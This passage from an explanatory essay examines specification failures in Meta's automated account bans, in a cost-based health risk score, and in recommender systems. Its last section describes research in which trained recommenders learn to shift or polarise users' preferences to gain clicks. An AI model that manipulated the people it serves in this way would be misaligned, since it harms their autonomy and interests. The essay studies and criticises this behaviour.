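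In July 2026 the New York Times described five more cases. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) recounts the case of Camille Hanson. She runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, it replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

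Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened.

Rodney's case is not a specification failure. If the hackers posted the material, the software may have correctly identified what the account contained, and the faults lay in the account's security and in an appeals process that failed to detect the theft. The published facts are not enough to classify Hanson's case. A classifier could have mistaken an ordinary advertisement for a scam, a reviewer could have misread a post, or something on the account could have broken a rule. Meta could resolve this by identifying the post.

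These cases are too few to show how common wrongful bans are, and the larger figures in circulation don't measure that either. A petition demanding that Meta answer for wrongful bans had passed 64,000 signatures by the end of April, according to People Over Platforms' *64,000+ Signatures and What Comes Next* (2026), but people can sign without having lost an account. When the petition had 35,000 supporters, People Over Platforms (2025) reported having heard from hundreds of people with similar stories. The organisers blame "AI errors", but a banned user generally cannot see whether the decision came from a model, a match against a bank of known violating content, or a human reviewer.

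### Handing more of the work to language models

In March 2026, as these complaints mounted, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years to enforce its rules across its apps. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that Meta plans to rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its moderators. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* quotes the company as saying that the systems suit repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

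San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* reproduces several of the early test results that Meta used to support the plan. The new system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with an error rate over 60% lower. It also prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looked harmless to a reviewer. A tool that does this reliably could prevent some cases like Rodney's. But Meta selected these examples, and it would be unwise to assume similar gains where a decision depends on dialect or on an exception to a rule.

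Reports conflict on who will decide appeals. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people will handle the most "complex, and high-stakes decisions". daily.dev, summarising a TechCrunch report, gives appeals against account bans as an example. The Next Web reports that AI will handle appeals, and that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. Both reports could be accurate if people supervise the appeals system without reading most appeals, which would make little practical difference to someone in Hanson's position.

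### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was the Oversight Board's first ruling on an account ban. It upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts had placed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board normally cannot hear appeals against account bans, but Meta chose to refer this case.

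Even this correct ban revealed a serious failure to catch violations. Meta did not review the threats promptly, and the journalist had to complain to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed an abusive post about her. It identified the threats and closed the account only after her second. A company that judged its moderation only by precision would not notice such delays, because precision is calculated only from the removals it makes.

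The penalties were also poorly graduated. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts. Its penalty short of a permanent ban is to block live broadcasting, which it had done to the man ten times. This has no effect on the many people who never broadcast live, and the man's offences were ordinary posts, which it did not restrict. The Oversight Board suggested that suspending a user's ability to post would be more likely to change behaviour. A temporary suspension would also do less damage than a permanent ban when Meta penalises someone by mistake.

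More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, and others said strangers had hijacked their accounts. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board did not verify these claims and called many of them anecdotal. They are still closer to evidence than signatures, because the commenters describe what happened to them.

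The Board's main conclusion about appeals was that they are ineffective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". If a model bans someone because it misclassifies a photograph, running it on the same photograph again will normally produce the same result. An appeal needs new information, such as the user's explanation, or a different reviewer. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and borderline cases to get priority for human review. It also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they close, under which rules, and in which regions and languages, but it does not ask for the number closed wrongly.

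Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these points as principles for the industry rather than as formal recommendations. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation that had submitted comments, welcomed the principles and argued that Meta should allow an appeal for any violation.

### What "less than 0.1%" means

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1% of the "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram, and removed less than 0.1% incorrectly, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If people produced 200 billion pieces, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million of them in those three months.

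The actual count seems to have been lower. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative site The Post Millennial, Nightingale gives Meta's figures as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The total is about 53 million for the quarter, or more than 570,000 a day.

Mistaken removals as a percentage of all content are a poor measure of accuracy because most posts are never at risk of removal. If people had posted twice as much and Meta had made the same mistakes, this error rate would have halved. A user whose post has been removed needs to know what share of removals are wrong. Meta put its precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so mistakes made up less than 10% of removals on Facebook and less than 13% on Instagram.

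Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The share of wrong removals on Instagram would therefore have fallen from at most 13% to about 8%, a useful gain if those two figures cover the same kinds of removal. The share on Facebook changed little.

Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of the content it has acted on as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review an item, with a third to break ties, and that the measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions. This labelling should catch plain mistakes like the removal of the Colombian cartoon, since human reviewers recognised nearly all of those mistakes on appeal. It is less likely to catch mistakes the labellers also make, such as misreading a dialect.

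The overall average also hides differences between policies. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 10 million posts for incitement with 50% precision. Overall precision is then 93.5%, even though half the incitement removals are mistakes. Meta estimates precision separately for different harms before adding up its mistakes, so it must already have many of the figures needed to check whether this is happening.

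Meta had earlier reported that mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, after it relaxed enforcement of its less serious rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated this, and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. If a company halves its removals and the same share of them are wrongful, its wrongful removals also halve, even though its judgement is no better. Users still benefit when fewer harmless posts are removed, but they may also see more of the posts that Meta used to remove.

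In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". At the previous quarter's average rate, that would mean at least 570,000 additional wrongful removals per day, but Meta does not say how many days the increase lasted. These removals should not count as a specification failure, because the bug made the software depart from its design, whereas the nudity classifier did what it was built to do.

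Meta's other main measure, prevalence, can change when Meta reviews posts differently. In the same report, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. Meta later credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. This may be a real improvement, but Meta had also announced that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from a change in how it labels posts. Meta also gives no separate precision figure for nudity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models removed more breast cancer posts.

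### Why rare offences produce wrong bans

Meta calculates these precision figures for pieces of content, so they don't apply to account bans. Bans for rare offences are likely to be less accurate than ordinary removals, even if the software is equally good at both.

Imagine a classifier that checks 10 million accounts for child exploitation. It catches 95% of the accounts that break the rule and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. If 1,000 accounts are guilty, it correctly bans 950 of them. But 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 accounts is 9,999, so the platform bans more than ten innocent people for every guilty one. The same classifier looks far better if the offence is common:

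| Accounts that break the rule | Correct bans | Wrong bans | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1 in 100) | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1,000 (1 in 10,000) | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |

The classifier with 9% precision is still right about 99.9% of all accounts, so an engineer who judged it by overall accuracy would see nothing wrong. A program that banned nobody would be more accurate, at 99.99%. To reach 90% precision for the rare offence, the classifier could flag only about one innocent account in 95,000.

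These numbers are invented, and Meta has not published the real ones. Matching against a bank of known images should raise far fewer false alarms than a classifier that judges new images, provided the bank is correct. A platform also has good reason to accept some false alarms. Meta says Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in the last quarter of 2025.

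A second check can prevent many wrongful bans if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Running the same classifier again would clear nobody. But suppose reviewers look at all 10,949 flagged accounts before any ban, clear 95% of the innocent ones and confirm 95% of the guilty ones. About 500 innocent people would still lose their accounts, compared with 9,999 before, and precision would rise from 9% to 64%, though 47 or 48 more guilty accounts would escape a ban.

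Whether the low precision in this example is a specification failure depends on what the company wanted. If it set a target for catching offenders and never considered the harm of false accusations, the target was wrong. If it knew about the 9,999 and decided that reviewing them would be too expensive, the case is closer to a conflict of interest between the company and its users.

### Testing Meta's defence

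The Next Web quotes Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts as saying that Meta's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times raised. If so, the bans suggest that Meta's older automation made serious mistakes, but they aren't evidence against the language models. His reply doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

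The 13% figure is plausible and fairly modest. If staff make 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones, a tool that catches 10% more violations with 13% fewer wrongful removals would make 990 and 87, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. However, Roberts may have meant mistakes per decision. A tool that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions would make 74% more mistakes in total. Also, if staff handled the difficult cases and the tools the routine ones, the tools would seem more accurate even if they were no better than staff on the same cases.

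Meta could test the claim by giving the same random sample of cases to staff, the older tools and the new ones, then having outside reviewers judge the decisions without knowing who or what made them. It could also randomly assign banned users' appeals to either a person or the automated process, then compare how many users in each group get their accounts back and how many of those later break the rules.

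The success rate of appeals is, by itself, weak evidence of whether bans were correct. The 210 successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon were informative because they all concerned one image and were reviewed by people. Across all bans, the rate depends on which users appeal and on who or what reviews the appeals. An automated process that repeated its first decision would reverse almost no bans, and a company could present that low rate as proof that its bans were correct.

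The European Union's Digital Services Act should provide better evidence, because it requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The error rate would be most useful for assessing bans if Meta reported it separately for account closures and for each policy, and explained who had checked the decisions. A single rate for all automated decisions would mostly reflect decisions about spam. As SMEX notes, the act also requires platforms to give reasons for every decision against an account. Hanson, who works from Portugal, learned which policy Meta thought she had broken but not which post was at issue. Regulators or courts would have to decide whether that explanation satisfies the act.

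An outside audit of bans for child exploitation would be harder to arrange than one of ordinary posts, because the law restricts who may look at suspected child abuse material. But a random sample of only 100 of these bans would give the share that were correct to within about 10 percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 91% from 9%.

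## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

An outside audit of Meta's bans would need somebody to judge each case again. Auditing an American health-care risk score was easier, because a hospital's records already contained both the costs the score predicted and the illness it was meant to find. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the two for the same patients, which nobody has managed for a social media feed.

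Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so the score has to identify the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, puts the figure for this product at 70 million.

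### Why the developers chose cost

The software's stated goal is to find people with complex health needs, but the label it learns to predict is medical spending. It uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total spending in the following year. It does not use race.

Cost was a reasonable choice. Sicker people generally get more treatment, and insurers have a record of what they paid for each patient, whereas illness has no single measure. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

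But spending depends on getting treatment as well as needing it. In a *Nature* article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper". Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, but a patient may still have no transport, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Trust in doctors also affects whether patients get care. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

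Black patients at the hospital cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help them. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and white patients with the same score later had the same costs, and whether they were equally ill.

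| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the cutoff for the top 3% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two groups' costs were nearly equal, so the model predicted cost about equally well for both. But at the cutoff, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

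A more accurate prediction of cost would not have closed this gap. Suppose each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat in patients who can easily see a doctor and $2,400 in patients who can't, and the programme admits everyone expected to cost at least $12,000. A perfect cost predictor would admit patients in the first group once they have four conditions and patients in the second once they have five. A less accurate predictor would sometimes admit someone from the second group with four. Obermeyer and colleagues' results weakly support this. They fitted a new cost model to the hospital's patients instead of a national sample, and its top 3% was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial score. The comparison is loose, though, because the two figures come from different sets of patients.

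To estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced a white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it overstates what a real correction could achieve. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are unknown when the score is calculated. It also never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient, so 46.5% is not the share that would result from ranking everyone by illness.

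Doctors' choices about whom to enroll had little effect on the share of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### Changing the label

*No computation without representation* (2020) calls the fault "a mis-specified objective function" and suggests that a more diverse team might have noticed it before release. That may be true, but any team could have found it by plotting illness against the score for each group. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training three new models that differed only in their label. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing, and again left out race. The table shows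 the share of all costs and conditions accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

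Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected, to 26.7%. This figure is a better guide than 46.5% to what a new label can do, because the model had to predict illness from the previous year's claims. However, the patients it selected accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than those selected by the cost model.

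After this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the software's data and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The teams planned to put an improved version into a future release, and the researchers took no payment for the work.

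The 84% figure comes from a test on past records. It shows that the manufacturer could remove most of the measured gap without new data or a new statistical method, but not that more Black patients got a nurse or that their health improved. Few of the platforms' repairs are as well documented.

### Whether an insurer should want to predict cost

An insurer could reply that it wants to spend less, so a score that predicts spending is correctly specified. The gap in illness would then reflect a conflict of interest between the insurer and some of its patients.

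The results above weaken that defence, because they gave even an insurer that cared only about money a reason to change the label. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergency visits and hospital stays, and they tend to raise spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer should therefore look for people with high avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs was better at finding them than the total-cost model, and its top group was 21.0% Black. Even the illness model found nearly as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model. The figures for avoidable cost are approximate, because the researchers counted emergency visits and hospital stays as avoidable, although no nurse could prevent some of them.

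The manufacturer checked the finding on its own data and helped look for a repair. It would have had little reason to do this if it had been content with the outcome, so its response also points to a specification failure. The evidence is less clear for the insurers and hospitals that bought the score, because some may have preferred a cost prediction even after learning what it left out.

### What a count of illnesses misses

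A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for illness. It treats mild and severe cases of the same disease alike, which is why the laboratory tests were a useful check. More seriously, a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor has found it. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) warn in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that a model trained on diabetes diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. Poor access lowers both the number of recorded illnesses and the cost of treating them, so the true gap at the hospital may have been larger than the measured one.

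*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) tests a partial remedy on diabetes data that include people's true condition. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk. When a model also estimated how far poor access to care had prevented diagnosis, its predicted risks matched the actual rates. But this model relied on an assumption about access that came from outside the data.

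The programme can also change the records. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalyses the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, and finds that cost misclassifies enrolled and unenrolled patients at quite different rates. Closer supervision may lead to more treatment, and so to higher costs for equally ill people. Enrolling a patient this year could then raise next year's score without any change in the patient's health.

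A hospital needs to know which patients would gain most from the programme, and even a perfect measure of illness would not identify them. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most. But a man with seven conditions may already have all the care that could help him, while a woman with two may need only a nurse who makes sure she takes her insulin. A hospital could test the assumption by offering places at random to patients with different levels of illness and comparing the results. Without such a trial, the illness label remains only a proxy for benefit, though a better one than cost.

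Sometimes cost is the only label available. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trains simple and complex models on future costs, using the same released data, and concludes that leaving out some predictors can make a score both fairer and more accurate about need. Information about a patient's access to care, for instance, makes cost predictions more accurate partly by lowering the scores of ill people who seldom get treatment.

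### Cost-based scores since the study

The original finding, from one hospital, also holds in national data. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) examined survey responses from 2015 and 2016. Among the Americans with the highest medical spending, Black people had slightly higher costs than white people but were considerably sicker, judging by their illnesses, emergency visits and nights in hospital.

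Despite the criticism, predicting future expenses was still "a common strategy" for choosing patients for care management five years after the study, according to Coots and colleagues. The US Department of Health and Human Services has set requirements for dealing with bias in clinical algorithms, but researchers have not agreed on the best way to meet them. Removing race from the inputs, a popular remedy, would not have changed this software, which never used race. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* found a case in which including race helped. Family history records were less complete for some races than for others, and an algorithm without race underestimated Black participants' risk.

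Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed recent audit in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*. They used 48,784 patient-years (one patient observed for one year) of synthetic records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released instead of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then grouped patients whose histories suggested similar levels of illness.

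The score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient-year compared with 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, a third of the total, and too many for the healthier groups. For the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, it predicted 4.3 compared with a true average of 7.7. A score trained to predict cost can therefore underestimate illness in very sick people of any race.

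The audit also separates two sources of the racial gap. Black patients were more likely to have high blood pressure (49% of their patient-years, against 33% for white patients), and the score was too low for everyone with that condition. Within that group, the score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients. Raising every score in the group would reduce the first source of the gap but not the second.

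Modenesi and colleagues then compared two models that differed only in their label. Training on illness instead of cost removed most of the racial gap, though an overall difference of 0.13 conditions remained. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap the illness model did not have. Maternity care may explain some of this gap, since it costs money but is not a chronic illness. These results come from synthetic records and may not hold exactly for the real patients.

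### Why this failure was measurable

Obermeyer and colleagues could link each patient's score to their bills and later test results. They knew the model's objective and inputs, so they did not have to guess at the cause. The hospital recorded illness whether or not the programme had accepted the patient. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the observations, so the score had little influence on the data used to judge it.

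Outsiders usually don't know a social media feed's objective and inputs. The company that runs the feed does, but it lacks the second measurement. It records nearly every click and minute but seldom learns whether users were glad of them, since few answer surveys and those who do are not typical. The feed also largely decides what people see, so the company has no record of how they would have felt about the posts it left out. There is also no agreed test, like the one for blood sugar, of whether an evening on a feed was well spent.

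Researchers with full access to a platform's engagement logs would be like auditors who had a hospital's bills but not its medical records. Obermeyer and colleagues would have found very little wrong with the score from the bills alone, because Black and white patients with the same score had almost the same medical costs.

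## Recommenders that could learn to change their users

The health-care score had little influence on how ill patients were, so Obermeyer and colleagues could use patients' illnesses as a fixed standard for judging it. A feed, however, can change the standard its users judge it by. If users come to like whatever it shows them, clicks and satisfaction ratings will both rise, even if they would have objected to the change beforehand. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks will learn to change users in this way.

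### Russell's claim

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that for an algorithm trying to get the most clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post, quotes this passage and calls it bold and surprising. Russell also writes that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so a system might get more clicks by making moderate people extreme.

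Predictability helps the system only if it brings more clicks. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing. Someone who clicks on nine in ten posts about one subject and ignores the rest is worth more than someone who clicks on half of everything, provided the system has identified the subject.

A recommender can learn to change its users only if three conditions hold. Its objective must count later behaviour, because changing someone's taste increases reward only afterwards. Its training must let it learn how today's recommendations affect what the user does later. Users must also be susceptible to changes that increase reward. If any of these conditions is missing, a feed may still change people, but only as a by-product.

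The last condition probably holds to some degree. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, write that increasing evidence suggests the content people see shapes their preferences directly, and they mention radicalisation and rabbit holes. The YouTube audits provide little evidence that recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers, but seven weeks of X's ranked feed did change some users' political opinions. It is harder to establish that any system has learned to exploit such effects.

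### A two-step example

A myopic recommender scores only the user's next action. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to maximize total reward over a series of actions, so the system can choose an action that brings less reward now if it leads to more later.

Suppose a man has a 50% chance of clicking on any gardening video a site offers him and a 30% chance of clicking on the first video it offers about a feud between two celebrities. After that first offer, he wants to know how the story ends and clicks on 90% of the feud videos that follow. His interest in gardening does not change.

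A myopic system offers him gardening both times, because 50% is higher than 30%, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click. A system that counts both steps offers him the feud twice, for an expected total of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 clicks. Its expected clicks are 0.2 lower at the first step, but that step changes his taste and makes him more likely to click at the second.

The result depends on how many steps ahead the system counts clicks. If the first feud video raised his interest only to 60%, offering the feud twice would bring 0.9 clicks, fewer than gardening. Over three steps the two plans would tie at 1.5, and over four or more the feud would bring more clicks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the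 average reward per step after the switch is higher than the system could ever get without it, causing the switch is the best plan over a long enough period.

Short horizons are only a partial remedy, because a short-horizon system doesn't account for delayed costs any more than for delayed gains. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but later reduces users' trust in the site, so a short-horizon system keeps recommending it, while a long-horizon system can learn to stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon to reduce clickbait therefore meets the first condition for Russell's claim.

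### Shifting the audience by selection

A system that engineers intend to be myopic can still end up favouring long-run influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a click predictor can become more accurate by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the system behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and they warn that a change in the training method can reveal it.

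In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses between two moves, one of which loses half a point now but earns a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the program to count only the current turn, so it should avoid that move, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make that move. Copies that had made it earlier were receiving the full point when the researchers compared scores, so the selection favoured those copies even though none was planning ahead.

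The researchers tried the same selection method on a simulated news site. The top article increased readers' interest in its subject, and readers who disliked it became less likely to return. Selecting among 20 recommenders made them more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the make-up of the audience change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence on users.

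Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moved each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that another learner would get the benefit of any change it made. This largely worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

The researchers programmed the simulated readers to change, and found that selection made them change faster. Companies do something similar when they test several sets of ranking weights on different users for weeks and keep the set that brings the most return visits. If one set retains users by changing their tastes, the comparison will favour it, even if each ranking is myopic and nobody at the company knows why that set did better.

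### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that does count later rewards. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions or tastes as part of a policy for getting more engagement over time. The system can learn from clicks alone that certain sequences of posts lead to more engagement, without an explicit model of the user's opinions.

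Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for either of the others. Each right-wing post tended to make left-wing users more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75%, and left-wing posts had the corresponding effect on right-wing users. The researchers based this rule on a study in which seeing opposing views on social media made some people more polarised.

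Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by provoking people. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts are enough to push him to the limit, they bring 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing posts after them bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The system learned much the same plan. In roughly the first quarter of a session, it tested a left-wing user's reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed mostly right-wing posts until about halfway, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they liked, because the rule did not affect them. The same three stages appeared with users it had not been trained on.

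A much cruder policy collected about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though a similarly rewarding alternative existed. The result also suggests that a company could forbid the manipulation and lose few clicks, at least in this small simulation. The cruder policy was not entirely harmless, since its random posts would have provoked some users by chance.

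The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists. It cannot show that one exists in a real feed, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would react. When Liu and colleagues tested slanted recommendations on real people, the recommendations had limited effects on their attitudes.

### Estimating and penalising the change

Before launching a new recommender, a company could try to predict how it would change people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how the users' tastes would develop under a different recommender. The simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those tastes.

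The researchers scored each recommender in three ways. They measured engagement in the usual way, then scored the same items by the tastes users started with and by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. They trained the penalised versions on the sum of the three scores instead of on engagement alone.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
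|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run system got the most engagement, but its users would have found its choices worthless by the preferences they started with. The myopic system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. Penalising the long-run system restored most of the lost value but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would consider it so.

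These figures rely on the simulated users' true tastes, which no real company could observe. When the researchers used estimated tastes instead, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the unpenalised long-run system's combined score came out too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. A company that used this method to decide whether a recommender was acceptable, rather than to choose the better of two, could therefore approve a harmful one.

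The standard of "natural" change is also debatable. The researchers used random recommendations to approximate life without a recommender, but someone without a feed might read a newspaper or talk to friends. They also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a system optimizing for the long run would gain from changing users, which may not be true everywhere.

### Whose preferences should count

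Even with better estimates, the penalty leaves a specification question open. If a system changes what someone wants, somebody has to decide whether to judge the system by the person's old preferences or the new ones. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first theory scores −100 by his current preferences, and showing him each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. If the system adds up his reactions as they happen, converting him gives a positive total from the third step onwards. Recommenders trained on long-run clicks work this way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

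Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would try to keep him believing them and draw him back if he began to doubt them. Serving people's original preferences can also lead them into lives they come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

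The paper compares eight standards and finds a fault in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if the person finally approves |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become fixed, or the later person is miserable |
| The person as he or she would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping people change for the better, and may still influence them badly |
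| The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| The person now, counting only the next step | Clickbait remains attractive and the system is less useful |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody must choose, and serving that version may still change the person |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Again, the only permitted policy may be to do nothing |

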